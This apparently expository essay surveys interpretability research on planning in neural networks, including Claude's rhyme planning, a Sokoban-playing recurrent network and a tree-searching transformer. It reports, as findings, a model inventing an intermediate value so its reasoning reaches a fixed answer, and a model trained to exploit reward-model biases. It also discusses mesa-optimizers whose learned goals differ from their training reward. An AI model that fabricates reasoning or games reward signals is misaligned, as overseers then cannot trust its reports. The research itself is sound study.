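A poet who has settled on "rabbit" may choose the earlier words of the line as a means of reaching it. The small models look more like a writer who merely keeps to a rhyme scheme, since they respond to a sound and use it late. Such a writer chooses each word for its meaning and uses the required sound to decide between close options.

Claude's behaviour is closer to the first. Inserting "rabbit" led to different lines in different poems. In one, a rabbit's path appeared in the moonlight, and in a poem about books, the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". The model also wrote toward "green" where "green" did not rhyme, so it was not only enforcing a rhyme. Lindsey's group reports a stronger case outside verse, in which the model started with a target answer for the end of its written reasoning and worked backward, making up an intermediate value that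 would lead to that answer.

Writing toward a word does not require wanting it, however. Suppose a network has some way of fixing the last word and then simply predicts what comes before it. By the rules of probability,

P(next word | text, last word) ∝ P(next word | text) × P(last word | text, next word)

Backward planning can be done by prediction alone. Suppose that after "His hunger was", the word "a" has a probability of 0.3 and "like" a probability of 0.1, and that the line goes on to end in "rabbit" 1% of the time after "a" and 20% of the time after "like". The probability of continuing with "a" and ending in "rabbit" is then 0.003, and the probability for "like" is 0.02. Fixing "rabbit" as the last word therefore makes "like" nearly seven times as probable as "a", instead of a third as probable.

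The last factor in the equation is also a value function, for an agent that earns a reward of 1 when the line ends in "rabbit" and 0 otherwise. A network that wrote optimally toward its planned word would have to compute something equivalent. The attribution graph for "like" shows no sign of this estimate. It runs from "rabbit" to features for comparisons, which could be a learned association between a noun and a common way of introducing it. The features for planned words also show no sign of the estimate, since they are active wherever the word appears, not just when the model is planning.

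To help distinguish the two possibilities, researchers could insert "rabbit" at the newline and block the usual route to it by forbidding the model to use "like" or "as". A model that estimates which words can still lead to "rabbit" should find another way to end the line with it, as the planner in the four rooms found another way to G. A model with a fixed association should more often miss the word or use it where it makes no sense.

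Whether models compare alternatives is also uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues say that Claude considers several possibilities, because "rabbit" and "habit" are active together and suppressing one leads the model to use the other. That is enough for the fourth claim on the ladder, which requires only that the network represent alternatives. But if each feature simply promotes its own word, suppressing the stronger one would have the same effect without any part of the network judging which word would make the better line.

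In one coding example, the untuned Gemma model had features for both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong one, but it wrote the wrong formula. When Nainani's group suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula.

The closest this work comes to finding evaluation is in a different model, which Anthropic trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those biases that was active on all 100 chat-style prompts they tried, whatever the subject. The model often added a verse about the poem it had just written, although its training had never directly rewarded this. Suppressing this feature and related ones cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Information about what earns reward therefore influences what this model writes. In the graphs, though, the features promote particular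 additions and do not compare possible answers by scoring them. When the model recommended chocolate for soup, a habit that its training had rewarded, most of the influence came from ordinary recipe features.

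## Reading planning from the weights of a Sokoban network

The experiments on language models found planned words but no clear sign that a model compares them. Researchers have learned more about planning from a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, because it is small enough for them to read much of its method from the weights. They can explain how it builds a route for a box, abandons a route that hits a wall, and chooses between two routes that would both work.

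### Three layers, run three times

Guez and colleagues built the network around three convolutional LSTM layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that uses gates to control what it stores and what it passes on. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. To update a number, the layer computes four gates, i, j, f and o, from the board, the layer before it and its own last output. It then calculates

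c = f × (old c) + i × j

h = o × tanh(c)

where c is the stored state and h is the output. The gates j and f lie between 0 and 1, so a j near 0 blocks new information. The gates i and o lie between −1 and 1, and the function tanh squeezes any number into that range.

A tick is one run through all three layers, and the network runs three ticks before its policy and value heads produce their outputs. Its training was model-free and never required it to predict the next board or output a plan.

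Information in these layers travels only one square per convolution, except for summaries pooled over the whole board. A long route therefore takes several ticks to form, and researchers can observe it at each stage. Carrying memory from one game step to the next also seems to reduce the number of layers a network needs. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), recurrent networks of a related design earned their highest return in Sokoban with four layers. Networks without recurrence did best with eight layers but still earned less.

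### Plans that form and change

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They tested these conditions one at a time, starting with probes. In addition to the probes for the next box push at each square, they trained probes for the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, again with "never" as an option. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so they could label the positions in a level only after the agent had finished it.

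Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the raw board. Giving a probe a 3 × 3 block of squares instead of one square greatly improved the raw-board probes but made little difference to the activation probes. The network therefore appears to store each planned move at the square where the move will happen.

The researchers drew the decoded moves as arrows on the board, and the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions more accurately.

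The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker so far. In some levels the decoded route first took a shortcut that would not work, then changed to a longer route. In others, a box switched to a different target. The paths also adapted when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, as a planner would adapt to the closed door in the four rooms. These are selected examples, and Bush's group describes them as suggestive. A plan could also change because later ticks correct an error, without the network scoring either version.

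For the last condition, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. The routes were for the agent in one set of levels and for a box in the other. At every step, the researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the probe's direction for the first move of the long route to a single square, until the agent made that move. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

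| Layer edited | Agent's route changed | Same edit with random vectors | Box's route changed | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers specified only the first move of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also changed to the long route. One plan replaced another, which is stronger evidence than the chess experiments produced. The random vectors also worked fairly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. Each set had 200 levels, but they were rotated and reflected versions of only 25 designs.

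Bush and colleagues also examined the network after every million steps of early training. As the probes became more accurate, the agent gained more from extra thinking time. Many abilities improve together during training, so this correlation alone does not show that one depends on the other. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of the same kind of planning across the layers of a network without recurrence, so recurrence may not be essential.

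### Channels that store future moves

A probe combines many channels and doesn't show where the plan comes from. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected each of the 96 channels in a network they had trained. *Interpreting learned search*, the first version of their paper, reports 20 channels for the movement of boxes and 10 for the movement of the agent, each tied to one direction. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Another 29 channels combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. The other 37 mark the positions of objects, hold the next action or have no clear meaning.

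Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, such as one moving right and another later moving down. If a single set of channels held both moves, they would conflict. The network avoids this with separate short-term channels, for roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, for about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The later move is stored in a long-term "down" channel. The short-term "right" channel keeps the j gate of the short-term "down" channel almost shut, so the later move cannot enter. When the first box has passed, the "right" activation disappears, the gate opens and the "down" move enters the short-term channel.

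The researchers tested whether the path channels carry the plan from step to step by erasing only what these channels had stored from earlier steps. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers repeated the test on 37 of them chosen at random, and the rate still fell by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the stored information the agent needs, though some is elsewhere.

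They also checked the labels by editing the channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box-movement channels, compared with 82.5% for the probes from their 2024 study. It worked in only 53.2% of cases with the agent-movement channels, which the researchers attribute to these channels affecting the action only when the agent is not pushing a box. Channels that hold the next action had the highest success rates, above 98%, as expected given that they feed almost directly into the output.

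How the network turns its plan into an action is also fairly clear. The agent has to stand behind a box to push it, so the agent-movement channels copy the box's planned path, shifted by one square, and add a path from the agent's position to the box. Other channels pick out the move planned for the agent's current square and spread it over the whole board, where the output layers read it.

### Building and pruning a route

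The layers that first process the image start a route by activating a few squares ahead of each box in the direction of a possible push. At a target they work in reverse. The "right" channel becomes active to the left of the target, because a box whose last push is to the right has to come from the left.

The recurrent weights then lengthen these segments. In a convolution, a kernel is the small grid of weights that sets how much each neighbouring square contributes. The researchers found kernels that extend a path in a straight line, one square at a time, with separate versions for working forward from boxes and backward from targets. Other kernels turn the path by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The straight kernels have larger weights, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

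These kernels encode the Sokoban rule that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, so Taufeeque and colleagues call them part of a transition model in their published abstract. A complete transition model would also give the state of the whole board after a push, but this network treats each box separately and has no unified representation of that state.

Paths stop extending at walls and targets because other weights add negative values there, which cancel the activation spilling over from the end of the path. At a wall, the value can become strongly negative, and the same kernels that extended the path then carry this negative value back along it, which can erase the path.

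The researchers followed this process in a 20 × 20 level where the route traced back from the target reaches a junction. One branch continues straight up and the other turns left. The straight branch gets more activation and suppresses the left branch, but after another turn it runs into a wall. A negative value forms there, spreads back to the junction and weakens the straight branch. The left branch then takes over and connects with the path coming from the box. When the researchers reversed the sign of the value at the wall, the network kept the straight branch and planned a route through the wall.

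They repeated this test on 512 levels, looking for moments when the activation at a planned square fell by more than half just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Changing the neighbour's sign prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers attribute the difference to other sources of negative values in short-term channels, namely competition between directions and rules that help the agent avoid getting stuck. The results therefore support pruning well for moves far in the future, while in the nearer part of the plan pruning accounts for about half of such falls.

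### Two equal routes

In one level, a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, either down and then right or right and then down. By the second tick of the first step, both routes are visible in the channels, and the "down" and "right" activations at the box's square are about equal. The network extends both routes for several more ticks.

The choice comes from weights that connect the short-term channels of different directions at the same square. Each channel strengthens itself and subtracts from the others. The self-strengthening weight for "down" is slightly larger than the one for "right", which breaks the tie. By the last tick of the second step, "down" is the chosen direction at the box's square.

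A simplified calculation shows how such a small difference can decide between two directions. Suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, and on every tick each becomes 1.3 times its own value minus 0.4 times the other's. After one tick they are 0.476 and 0.442. After six they are about 0.51 and 0.03. Without the subtraction, both would grow at the same rate and "right" would stay at 96% of "down".

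The researchers tested this by setting the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so it doesn't erase plans the agent needs later.

This experiment provides evidence that was missing for the rhyming couplets. The network represents two complete alternatives, and the researchers have identified the weights that make one suppress the other. The comparison happens at single squares, with no separate list of finished plans, but the activation at each square reflects information that the kernels have carried from elsewhere on the route.

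The method seems to recur across training runs. Taufeeque's group trained four more networks from different random starting points. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most had the same competition between directions. In the main network, the competition appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

### Larger boards

The network was trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and the activation representing a planned path weakens with distance. If each one-square extension kept 90% of the activation, 12% would remain after 20 squares and about 1.5% after 40. The network solves the 20 × 20 version of the level with the junction but fails on the 30 × 30 and 40 × 40 versions.

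This explains why strengthening the weights helped the network solve the 40 × 40 level. The main text of the published paper gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 for that size and shows a 40 × 40 board where 1.4 trapped the plan in a loop and made activations elsewhere change chaotically. The figure of 1.4 is therefore doubtful, but the result still supports the researchers' account of why the network fails on large boards. With a factor of 1.2, the network also solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 at the original weights.

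The researchers scaled all the weights that the layers use to update and maintain their hidden state, not just the extension kernels. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. They also had to replace the output layers, which accept only a 10 × 10 board, with a small probe that correctly predicts the original network's next action 77.9% of the time.

### Is the path's strength a value?

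Before the network existed in its present form, Garriga-Alonso (2023), in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, expected to find candidate plans inside it, along with evaluations of how well each plan served the network's objectives. Two years later, he and his colleagues argued that the activation of a path encodes both. The activation's location and channel give the route, and its strength helps determine whether the network keeps the route.

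The first version of the paper had "transition model and value function" in its title. The later title, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, includes neither term. The body of the first version was already more cautiously worded than the title, and mostly called the activations "analogous" to a value function. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues wrote "sort of a value function" in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for the conference where the paper appeared.

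Path activations could be an implicit value because they give each route its own strength, while the trained value head gives a single estimate for the whole position. Positive and negative evaluations spread along a path, and changing a negative evaluation can make the network keep a route it would otherwise have dropped. This is better evidence of evaluation than a probe that predicts success, because it shows that the evaluation affects which route the network chooses.

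But a value function would also count the penalty of 0.1 for every step. According to the first version of the paper, the path activations do not encode the length of a plan at all. The researchers tested this on a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares, setting the hidden state so that both routes were already drawn except for the last two squares. Both reached the target, but the longer route won because its last part was a straight extension, which gave it more activation on arrival.

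If this were the last box, and ignoring the steps the agent takes to walk around it at turns, the training rewards and discount factor of 0.97 would give the 7-push route a return of about 8.5 and the 13-push route a return of about 6.5. A network that compared expected returns would have chosen the shorter route.

In ordinary play, the network usually picks short routes. All paths grow at the same limited speed, so a short route tends to connect a box with a target first, and competition between directions then suppresses the others. When the researchers left the network three squares to draw on the longer route and two on the shorter route, it chose the shorter one. The preference for short routes therefore comes from the limited speed at which paths grow, and no score for length is needed to explain it.

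The activations seem to measure whether a route works. Under these rewards, that matters much more than the route's length, since finishing a level earns 10 and six extra steps subtract only 0.6 before discounting. The researchers suspect that the value head accounts for length by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network would estimate how much a long plan lowers the reward for its value output but would not use that estimate to choose between routes.

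A simpler interpretation is that the strength of a path reflects the agent's tendency to take it. The short-term channels predict the next ten steps of box movement very accurately, as they would if they stored intended moves without evaluating them. Pruning is evidence against the simplest form of this interpretation, because it lets a wall at one end of a route affect the other end. Researchers could further distinguish the two interpretations by training the agent on levels where one colour of target earns more reward than another. If the activations encode value, the route to the more rewarding target should be stronger even when the other target is nearer, whereas if they encode only a working connection, the route to the nearer target should usually be stronger.

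Neither interpretation includes a reward model. The researchers found channels that mark where the targets are, but no component that scores how good it is to have a box on a target.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post by the network's developers at the research group FAR AI, called it a mesa-optimizer on the basis of its behaviour, before the analysis of its weights. A commenter asked how they knew that the network used the extra thinking time for search. It might instead be extracting more complex features of the current board, as a deeper network without recurrence would. That would not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires an internal search.

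Taufeeque's group later wrote that the analysis of the weights conclusively shows that "agentic" mesa-optimizers exist. The word "agentic" excludes a weaker case that other researchers had argued for, in which transformers carry out linear regression on examples in their input. This optimizes something but involves no actions.

The new evidence answers the commenter well on the question of search. The network generates more than one route, drops routes that fail and selects among those that remain. This meets the fourth and fifth claims on the ladder, so it counts as search in the sense used here, at least for the route of a single box. It is less clear how the network handles several boxes. It sometimes moves one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back, and the researchers cannot explain when it switches. Moving the agent by one square can also change which plan the network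 chooses, in ways unrelated to which plan is best.

Hubinger's definition also requires an explicit objective, which is harder to find in this network. The best candidate is something like "connect every box to a target without crossing a wall". The network explicitly represents the target positions and the negative values at obstacles, but the rule that boxes belong on targets lies in the weights that start paths from boxes and targets. The scores don't represent the preference for short routes, so it belongs to the agent's behavioural objective but not to any mesa-objective.

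To support its claim, Taufeeque's group similarly argues that the learned value differs from the training reward because it leaves out the cost of steps. The group considers this a harmless case of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues warned about. That argument assumes that path strength is a value function. If path strength only registers whether a route connects, the speed of the network's kernels accounts for the cost of steps, and the network need not have a different goal.

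Whether a network counts as a learned optimizer depends heavily on the definition. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an experiment that led to the Sokoban work. A convolutional network trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved a 33 × 33 maze, apparently by marking dead ends and spreading the marks back until only the path between start and goal was left. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too narrow for it to be useful in studying more capable learned optimizers. The Sokoban network handles a harder problem with irreversible moves, but its known goals are also limited to paths between things marked on a board.

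Researchers could test the objective more strongly by activating the target channels at an empty floor square and removing the signal from a real target. If the agent then pushed a box to the empty square from many different starting positions, and pruned routes that could not get there, those channels would be acting as the search's goal. Bush's interventions changed the route to a target but not the target itself. For now, the term "mesa-optimizer" describes the network's search better than its objective.

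### Climbing a tree from the goal

A transformer trained on a simpler problem also works backward from its goal. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters, about the size of the Sokoban network. Its input lists the connections of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, then the goal, which is at the end of a branch, and then the root. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of new trees.

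Suppose the path runs from the root through A, B and C to the goal. To write A, the network has to identify which branch leads to the goal. Its first layer links the two nodes in each connection. The second layer finds the connection that ends at the goal and retrieves C, the third retrieves B and the fourth retrieves A. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing an attention head's output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps, as expected if the head contributes only that node.

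For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at otherwise unused tokens, such as commas, and joins them at the end. Disturbing the stored paths had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, but a large effect when it was more than five steps away. If this is not enough, the network uses a heuristic that favours neighbouring nodes that are not dead ends.

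This is look-ahead, because nodes further along the path determine the next one. It involves less search than the Sokoban network's method. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so climbing from the goal never requires choosing between routes or scoring them.

A single chain in the transformer stops after five steps, when the layers run out, while a path in the Sokoban network can keep growing on every tick until it fades. A transformer can also get around its layer limit by writing out intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses single-layer transformers that write the path from the goal up to the root, detect that they have reached the root, and then write the path in reverse.
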